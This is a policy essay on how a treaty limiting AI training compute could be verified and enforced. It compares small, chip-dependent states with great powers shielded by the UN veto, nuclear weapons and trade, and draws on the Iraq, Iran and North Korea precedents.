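# Enforcing AI Limits against Great Powers and Small States

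## Treaty limits on AI, enforcement, and which states can resist it

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would forbid or cap some kinds of AI development in its member states, usually by limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. Most people who propose such agreements fear that AI much more capable than today's could escape human control; some worry more about misuse, or about war between states racing to build it. The members would eventually have to deal with a state that trained a forbidden system anyway, and their options would depend heavily on which state it was.

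If intelligence agencies found 10,000 AI chips running a training job above the ceiling, the options for stopping it would depend on where the data centre was. If it were in a small country that imports all its chips, borrows abroad and relies on an ally for its defence, other governments could stop the sale of chips and spare parts, cut the country's banks off from the dollar, and go to the UN Security Council, which can order every member state to impose sanctions and can authorise force. Most governments in that country's position would probably switch the machines off early on. If the data centre were in one of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States), that government could veto the resolution, and because it has nuclear weapons, bombing the building would risk a nuclear war. China and the United States also sell goods that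 the states imposing sanctions could not easily get elsewhere. These two countries are the most likely places to find such a training run, which would be just as dangerous there as in a small country.

### What an AI limit restricts

An AI limit is a treaty rule that forbids or caps some AI development. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication by a chip. The total for a training run is

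$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

where N is the number of chips, s the rated speed of each in operations per second, u the fraction of that speed the job achieves in practice, and t the running time in seconds. The field's yardstick is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia brought out in 2022. It can do about 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic common in training, and half of that is a good result in practice. At that rate the 10,000 chips in the example above would perform 10^24 operations in a little over two days.

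Proposed limits on training compute differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a figure, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upward. This limit is strict enough to rule out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

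The same draft also limits hardware, barring anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of chips (about $500,000 of equipment in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24, so someone who follows the hardware rule has little chance of breaking the training ban.

A limit on computation becomes less effective over time because algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable system each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research into AI algorithms, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Research restrictions are by far the hardest kind of limit to check, since satellites can't detect a few people working on a new idea.

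### Why inspectors can track chips

Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, and very few firms can produce them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered building, and that in the worst case the members could halt production. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

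Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Finding those chips means finding the buildings that house them, which is harder for smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

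At the rate assumed above, 100 H100s would reach the strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, in under eight months. Reaching the laxest, 10^27 FLOP, in the same time would take 100,000 H100s. Inspectors would therefore have to find something the size of a shipping container under the strictest proposal, and a complex that draws as much power as a small city under the laxest. They could miss even the complex, since Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner works to conceal it.

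Some of the tools for monitoring known chips are also missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the treaty proposals depend on technologies that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into the chip and cryptographic proofs of what it computed. Scher and Thiergart accept that most such methods need years of development, but argue that inspectors can often be used instead, visiting sites to count the chips and install cameras. Inspectors need the host government's consent, however, so verification also depends on whether anyone can pressure a government that refuses.

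### Verification, enforcement and deterrence

Verification finds the breach. Scher and Thiergart define its mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is keeping the rules, and they set enforcement aside as a separate matter. Enforcement is what other states do to a state after a suspected breach to stop it, reverse it or make it costly. (Technical writers sometimes use the word for controls on the chips themselves. A chip that will not run an unlicensed job is more like a lock than a penalty.)

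The technical literature covers verification in much more depth than enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would follow. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that other writers expect either the ordinary remedies (sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council) or a system in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them. Nobody has built such a system. Finke thinks that without one, material penalties would matter little to great powers, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

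Deterrence is the effect that the prospect of enforcement has on a state that has not yet cheated. A simple model from economics is enough to separate the parts. A breach is worth it to a state when

$$G > p \times q \times L$$

where G is what the state expects to gain, p the chance that others detect the breach, q the chance that they then act, and L what their action would cost it. The threat is credible when q is high, and q is high only if acting would be worth the cost to those who made the threat. Take some invented numbers. With p at 0.8, a small state that faces near-certain punishment (q = 0.9) and a heavy loss (L = 10) will hold back from any breach worth less than 7.2. A great power that faces a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 3 will hold back only if the prize is worth less than 0.24. Perfect inspections would raise that figure to 0.3. Better verification raises p, and the gap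 between the two states lies almost entirely in q and L.

### Protection by law, by nuclear weapons and by trade

The veto gives permanent members of the UN Security Council legal protection against Council enforcement. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Council decision on sanctions or force needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member may block measures against itself. It can also protect a friendly state, as Russia did in March 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The veto does not stop states from acting outside the Council, as Western governments have done in their sanctions on Russia since 2014.

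Nuclear weapons protect against invasion and large-scale attack because few goals are worth risking nuclear retaliation. They protect much less against a trade embargo, and they may not deter covert sabotage. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and some others are partly protected by a nuclear-armed ally.

A state has economic protection when other states need what it supplies or buys. In 2025, China answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the controls cut supplies to the United States and other countries, and that a year later the White House was still negotiating to return shipments to "appropriate levels". The United States has similar leverage over China through chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions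 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and in November the Commerce Department moved to restrict the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If that industry catches up, Washington will lose one of the few penalties it could impose on Beijing over an AI treaty.

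Economic protection is less secure than a veto or an arsenal because customers find other suppliers and an embargo hurts the state that imposes it.

For the purposes of AI limits, a great power is a state that can use law, nuclear weapons or economic weight to block collective measures against itself. A dependent state relies on other states for chips, markets, finance or protection, and those states can coerce it by withdrawing them. The policy institute Chatham House considers most developing countries dependent because they have little frontier AI of their own and rely on the United States or China for the technology.

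### Where particular states stand

Many states don't fit neatly into either description. The entries below are rough judgements, and the last two columns matter as much as the first two.

| State | Veto | Nuclear weapons | What others need from it | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | AI chip designs, cloud computing, dollar finance, its market | Taiwanese chip plants, Dutch machines, rare earths |
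| China | Yes | Yes | Rare earths, manufactured goods, its market | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Oil, gas, grain | Almost all advanced chips |
| United Kingdom, France | Yes | Yes | Finance, aerospace, mid-sized markets | American chips and cloud computing |
| India | No | Yes | A large market, software services, medicines | Advanced chips, imported energy |
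| North Korea | No | Yes | Very little, apart from arms for Russia | Chips, fuel, trade with China |
| Netherlands | No | No, but a NATO member | The machines that print advanced chips | American parts, NATO, the EU market |
| Taiwan | No, and not a UN member | No | Almost all advanced logic chips | American arms and backing, imported energy |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | Oil, investment capital, sites for data centres | American chips and military protection |

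Only the United States and China are strong on every measure that matters. Britain and France could veto a Security Council resolution and deter an attack, but if the United States stopped selling them AI chips, a forbidden project in either country would be set back within months. Russia is in a similar position, with a worse supply of chips. In their ability to resist AI limits, all three are closer to dependent states than their seats on the Council suggest.

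North Korea poses a different problem. It has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has still built up its nuclear arsenal, so there is little left to take away, and its weapons make an attack very risky. But it cannot make advanced chips. A treaty would have to restrain North Korea by keeping chips out, because punishing it afterwards has a poor record. India has nuclear weapons and a market that other governments court, but no veto on the UN Security Council. A coalition could sanction India, but many members would not want to.

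The Netherlands and Taiwan are small, but each has a near-monopoly that the whole AI industry depends on. Both would find it hard to use that position to resist an AI limit. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say in where they go, and the Dutch government has kept the most advanced ones out of China since 2019 under American pressure. If Taiwan carried out a threat to stop TSMC's exports, it would wreck its own economy and harm the country it relies on for defence. Both states would have more influence in enforcing a limit, because tracking new chips would be close to impossible without their cooperation. That should give them a say in how the rules work. The Emirates have money, energy and a growing number of data centres, but the chips in those centres come under American licence. They could bargain over the terms of an AI limit but could not defy one for long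 if Washington supported it.

### No treaty yet

As of December 2026, no binding treaty caps AI development. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit training. In July, 29 states signed a treaty to found an intergovernmental body in Shanghai (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), but its stated purpose is cooperation.

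Much of the pressure for more limits on AI comes from states that do not lead in the technology. In September the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). A few days later Singapore suggested a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to the UN's account in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres wants the framework within a year, according to Euronews'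 *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

That looks optimistic. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a UN conference on autonomous weapons ended two days before the Barbados summit with an agreement to keep talking until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. In September, President Trump had told the General Assembly that Washington would refuse any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and training processes. The two governments agreed in 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but that agreement does not limit AI.

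If the great powers ever accept treaty limits on AI, sanctions and force will not be enough to hold them to those limits, so proposals for enforcement rely on other means. The oldest is reciprocity, in which one side responds to a violation by suspending its own commitments or withdrawing trade or chips. A more aggressive proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), has rivals threaten to sabotage any project that seeks AI dominance. Other proposals rely on each great power letting the other carry out inspections on its territory, so that neither has to fear that the other is secretly racing ahead. The most ambitious is a condominium, in which the United States and China would jointly administer the limits for the whole world, including the many states that had no part in writing them.

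## How enforcement works on small and dependent states

A coalition that catches a small state training a forbidden system would usually try milder measures before harsher ones. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose draft treaty sets a 10^24 FLOP ceiling, proposes sanctions, then cyberattacks on the project, then seizing or disabling its hardware. Diplomacy and chip embargoes would normally come earlier, and inspections somewhere in the middle. Some of these measures work within hours and others take years, which matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons.

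### Six measures, from a warning to an air strike

Diplomatic pressure usually begins with a private demand and can go on to visa bans and expelled diplomats. Any government can apply it alone, with almost no effort. It can work within weeks on a state that depends on the government making the demand. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer who had been spying for the CIA left for the United States, and the US government told Taiwan to close its largest research reactor. Taiwan closed it within months. A state that expects nothing worse to follow can ignore the demand and finish its training run.

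Cutting off chips requires the cooperation of the few countries that design and make them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that if China joined the United States and its allies in an embargo, no outsider could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. An embargo hurts a programme sooner if it rents its chips from a foreign cloud company, which can close the account the same day. A programme that owns its chips can't expand under an embargo, but it keeps the chips it has, and those take years to wear out or become obsolete. The embargoing states lose sales and give their other customers a reason to look for new suppliers.

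The United States can impose severe financial sanctions almost alone, because most foreign banks would rather lose a small country's business than lose access to the dollar. Trade sanctions require the participation of the target's neighbours and main trading partners, who also bear most of the cost. Neither kind shuts down a data centre directly. The target government has to decide that its programme isn't worth the economic damage, and that has usually taken years.

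Once inside, inspectors can stop a programme within days by counting the chips and sealing or removing them. But a government with something to hide will let them in only if refusing would be worse, so inspections need a threat of sanctions or force behind them. The inspectors cost little, but keeping the threat believable can mean stationing ships and aircraft nearby for years.

A state can launch a cyberattack without anyone else's permission. In 2009 and 2010, Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the American and Israeli governments, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of them, which delayed it by perhaps a year. The code also spread to computers around the world. Similar malware could corrupt an AI training run or shut down the computers' cooling within hours. But preparing it for a particular site can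 take months or years, and using it reveals the flaw it exploits.

Military strikes are the quickest way to stop a large data centre, which is normally above ground and shuts down when it loses power or cooling. The attacker needs aircraft or missiles within range, often needs to use a neighbour's bases or airspace, and must be willing to face retaliation.

### Chip access as a lever on host states

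The most ambitious attempt to use chip supply as a worldwide lever came in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups, as the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under an American arms embargo (including China and Russia) remained shut out, and everyone else could buy chips up to a cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the figures:

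- Eighteen allies and partners could buy without limit.
- Ordinary buyers in any other eligible country could import up to 50,000 advanced chips between them, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement that brought its export controls and security rules into line with Washington's.
- A company that met American security standards could get up to 320,000 chips over two years.
- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

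The purpose of the caps was to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, and they would be far too loose for a strict treaty limit. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,700 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in two weeks and 50,000 reach it in eleven hours. Even 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed limit, would take 50,000 H100s only about fifteen months. The Carnegie Endowment wanted to lower the licence-free threshold to around 300 chips, partly because a buyer could collect far more than 1,700 through shell organisations.

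Most of the rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and told officials not to enforce it. American chipmakers had complained that the rule would drive customers to China. PBS's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate the rule sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't count on the United States for AI. The Commerce Department bureau that had written the rule said it had "undermined U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries", according to the compliance-data company Kharon. These harms come from restricting most of the world at once, and a coalition that cut off one violator would lose much less.

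Since then the United States has mostly dealt with countries one at a time. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A separate rule from July, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), covers the Emirates. Under the two rules, access to advanced American chips is roughly as follows.

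| Where the chips are going | What the seller needs |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A licence, unless the buyer is the Emirati government or a company on an approved list |
| Saudi Arabia and most other Gulf states | A licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | A licence, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States |
| Most other countries | Usually no licence, unless the chips will serve companies from China or another embargoed country |

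The Gulf states have had to give a lot in return for American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The two countries reportedly had to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar invested in the United States (Tom's Hardware, *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). The July rule put G42 and a second Emirati firm, Core42, on the approved list, but they must apply again to stay on it if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. Few governments would accept such terms if they could buy comparable chips elsewhere.

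Smuggling is one of the lever's two weaknesses. After Washington restricted chip exports to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smugglers moved to Southeast Asia. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that new controls there would make them move again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Eighteen months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named Brazil as one of five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

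Washington also uses chips to pursue many aims at once. The Federal Register notice lists the Emirates' help in the 2026 war with Iran as one reason for giving them better terms. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the November rule came out as President Trump left for a summit with Xi Jinping, and after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. A host state that broke an AI limit might reasonably hope to avoid penalties by offering investment or military help.

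### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

Iraq was about as exposed to coercion as a state can be. Four days after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out early in 1991. That April, the Council passed Resolution 687, which made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons work, and kept the ban on Iraqi oil exports until it did. All five permanent members voted for the resolution. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the chemical, biological and missile inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear inspections.

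Iraq obstructed the UN inspectors from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were chasing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. In September they trapped 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not hand back documents it had found. UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. But Iraq did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995.

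By then the coalition was losing its unity. The embargo had impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and Russia, France and China wanted to ease it. In 1997 the American government said it would not agree to lift sanctions even if Iraq met its disarmament obligations, which removed much of Saddam Hussein's reason to cooperate. Iraq stopped working with UNSCOM in October 1998. The inspectors left on 16 December, and none returned for almost four years. The same day, the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air and missile strikes.

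After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The coercion had largely worked within months, but the governments applying it couldn't tell. Governments enforcing AI limits would have the same trouble, because a state that had given up its unregistered chips would find it very hard to prove that none were left.

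### Iran, from sanctions to air strikes

Iran was a harder target than Iraq because it was larger, had not lost a war, and sometimes had Russia and China on its side. Its secret enrichment work came to light in 2002, and the Security Council imposed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010. Over roughly the same period, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to many thousands, reaching about 19,000 by 2013. The sanctions that hurt most came from outside the Council. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it, and Iran's oil exports fell by about half.

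Serious negotiations followed, and in July 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, give up about 98% of its enriched uranium and accept very intrusive inspections. In return, the other parties lifted most of their sanctions. The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. If one party complained that Iran was cheating, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends on the Council could not use a veto to block them.

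President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Iran began exceeding them a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

By that time Israel had already attacked Iran, on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft had bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check either figure. The IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile, which dates from the day of the first Israeli attack, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%,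 enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In September 2026 the agency reported that it could not establish how much of the stockpile remains, in what form, or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. In June the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to return under an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). In late October he was still asking for access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

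*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page accompanying the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing an AI ban by force. The strikes are good evidence that a government may be willing to bomb a state without nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence that bombing solves the problem, because they wrecked the buildings and ended the inspections that kept track of the uranium. A state that expected an attack on its data centre could move some of the chips out first. One lorry could carry a hundred H100s, enough to break the strictest proposed limit within months.

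### North Korea and its protectors

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in 1993. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. But North Korea had a lot of artillery within range of Seoul, and the Pentagon expected a war to cause enormous casualties. The administration negotiated instead, and the resulting deal froze the reactor until 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, which lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Five days later the Security Council passed Resolution 1718, which banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries.

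The MIRI Technical Governance Team presents North Korea as an example of how the world can deal with a state that defies a ban, since most countries responded with crippling sanctions. The sanctions crippled much of the economy but did not stop the weapons programme. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017 and built missiles that can reach the United States. Outside analysts now estimate that it has around 50 warheads.

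Sanctions came closest to working when China took part. China accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's trade, and in 2016 and 2017 it voted for resolutions that banned North Korean coal, iron, textile and seafood exports and capped fuel imports. North Korea's exports to China fell by almost nine-tenths in 2018. In February 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the Council lifted most of those sanctions. President Trump rejected the offer, and the talks soon collapsed.

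Russia and China then became more protective of North Korea. In May 2022 they vetoed a resolution that would have added new sanctions. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel on the sanctions, forcing it to close. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN lost the people who traced the ships and front companies that broke them. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024.

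North Korea relies on both its own weapons and its neighbours for protection. Before it had nuclear weapons, its artillery deterred an attack, while its neighbours kept it supplied and blocked action at the UN. Israel also built nuclear weapons as a small state, and the United States has tolerated them and vetoed many resolutions against it. Libya had neither kind of protection when it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. NATO aircraft helped to overthrow its government eight years later, and North Korean officials have cited this as a reason to keep their own weapons.

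A small state that wanted to break an AI limit would probably look for a patron, since building its own nuclear weapons would take far longer. A patron could supply chips, rent out computing power, promise military help or use its veto. China could do this once it makes enough good chips to spare. The United States could do it now, for instance by overlooking a forbidden training run in an American-owned data centre in the Gulf. But a patron can also restrain a state, as Washington did with Taiwan in 1988 and China did for a time with North Korea. A small state is fairly easy to coerce if its patron helps, but if the patron refuses, the coalition is in effect in a dispute with a great power.

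### Months instead of decades

The Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree, as it did over Kuwait, but sanctions work slowly. Nine years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the 2015 deal. Governments had time to wait because nuclear programmes are slow too. North Korea started its reactor twenty years before it tested a bomb. By contrast, a forbidden training run on the clusters described earlier would take about two days under the strictest proposed limit and eight months under the laxest. Construction gives some extra warning, though perhaps not much. In 2024 the American company xAI built a data centre for 100,000 chips in 122 days. A coalition that noticed the building work on its first day would have about four months to stop the run under the strictest limit and about a year under the laxest.

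Enforcement also gets much harder once training ends. The finished system is a set of files that, unlike Iran's uranium, can be copied as well as hidden. The files for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would fit on a portable drive. Bombing the data centre at that point would make it harder to run the model on a large scale, but copies could already be in several countries.

Small states depend more on foreign help for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. North Korea has its own uranium and could build a reactor from 1950s designs, but no small state can make advanced AI chips without foreign help. That favours measures a coalition can put in place before anyone cheats, such as registering chips, keeping them in data centres whose foreign owners can shut off a customer, and agreeing in advance on penalties that need no further vote. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would also require any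 state leaving its proposed agreement to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its chip clusters. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such rule, and North Korea left with its reactor intact. A government that is leaving may well refuse to help, and the coalition would then have to seize the chips or cut off their power, possibly with a training run already under way.

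## Why the same measures fail against great powers

No coalition could seize the chips in a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia against the will of the American or Chinese government without starting a war. It could try milder measures, but it would lack the Security Council's authority and would badly damage its own trade. Some of these obstacles are harder to overcome than others, however, and great powers comply with many treaties that nobody could enforce against them.

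### The veto

A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council must abstain from votes on its own disputes only under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, where the Council can recommend a settlement but not impose one. Sanctions and force fall under Chapter VII, where the accused member keeps its veto.

The difference comes from a compromise in 1945. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over everything, including its own disputes, while Britain and the United States at first wanted any party to a dispute to abstain. At Yalta they agreed that parties would abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, where the Council would act rather like a court, but that the great powers would keep their veto over coercive measures. None of them would join an organisation that could order their forces into a war they opposed, let alone order a war against them. Smaller states objected. Security Council Report's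 *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes how the American senator Tom Connally told delegates at the founding conference that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy.

The veto is also nearly impossible to remove. Under Article 108, an amendment to the Charter needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Council.

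In a dispute over AI, the duty to abstain could at most lead to a recommendation, for instance that China let inspectors into a suspected site. Even that is doubtful, because permanent members have largely stopped observing the duty. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and a scholar's count of 16 violations between 1952 and 1990. In March 2014, when Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea, no Council member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain (Sievers and Daws 2017, *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*). The other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes.

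Some governments are trying to revive the rule. On 27 March, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution defining "party to a dispute" (Security Council Report, *April 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026), but nobody had formally tabled it by September (Gaston, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, 2026). Bhattacharjee argues in *The Judge Who Armed the War* (2026) that Russia should have abstained under the rule in November 2024, when it alone blocked a Council call for a ceasefire in Sudan, because the text only urged and recommended action. On that reading, a coalition that wanted an accused great power to abstain would have to leave every sanction out of its draft.

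The veto can also end monitoring. In *Beyond the Veto*, Gaston recounts how a Russian veto closed the UN mission in Western Sahara on 30 October 2026, after 35 years. A month earlier, the General Assembly had debated a Chinese and Russian veto of a panel of experts on the Iran sanctions, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). An AI inspectorate would be safer if the treaty gave it a permanent mandate that the Council never had to renew.

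### Ways around the Security Council

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Under Uniting for Peace, a procedure the Assembly adopted in 1950 during the Korean War, nine Council members or a majority of the Assembly can call an emergency session when a veto blocks the Council. Two-thirds of the members voting can then recommend sanctions, and arguably force, but no state has to follow a recommendation. Gaston points out that the procedure adds nothing to the Assembly's powers, and the World Court has held that matters requiring coercion belong to the Council.

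In May 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended an embargo on shipments of arms, oil and strategic materials to Communist China, whose troops were fighting in Korea. The United States and its allies were already restricting that trade, the Soviet bloc ignored the recommendation, and the war lasted another two years. A similar vote on AI would help governments that already wanted to impose sanctions justify them, and might persuade a few more to join.

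The Assembly can do more to gather evidence. In 2016, when the Council was deadlocked over Syria, it created a body to collect and preserve evidence of war crimes. It could create a similar body to investigate a suspected training run and publish satellite images, shipping records and whistleblowers' accounts. Investigators would still need the host government's consent to visit the data centre.

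The Assembly has had a weaker tool since 2022, when it decided to debate every veto within ten working days unless an emergency session was already dealing with the matter. United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), updated in August 2026, counts 20 vetoes under the rule and 14 debates, none of which produced a resolution. The debates do put some pressure on governments to justify themselves. Permanent members don't have to explain their vetoes, but up to the end of 2025, every member whose veto triggered a debate had chosen to speak.

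### Rulings against the United States and China

The International Court of Justice can rule against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction in some form. If the losing state ignores a judgment, Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the winner turn to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself.

The best-known example is the International Court of Justice case *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua sued the United States for arming the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. After the Court decided in 1984 that it could hear the case, the Reagan administration stopped taking part and withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed reparations. In July and again in October, the United States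 vetoed Security Council resolutions calling for compliance. New aid of $100 million for the Contras also became law in October. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, with no visible effect. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which needed American aid, dropped the claim.

China did not need a veto to defy a ruling on the South China Sea. The Philippines brought a case in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both states had joined, and China refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and that it had violated Philippine rights around several reefs. The convention makes such awards binding but creates no body to enforce them. China called the award null and void, kept the artificial islands it had built, and by 2018 had reportedly put missiles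 on some of them. A few months after the ruling, Chinese coastguards let Filipino fishermen back to Scarborough Shoal, but only after a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had set the award aside and gone to Beijing to seek investment.

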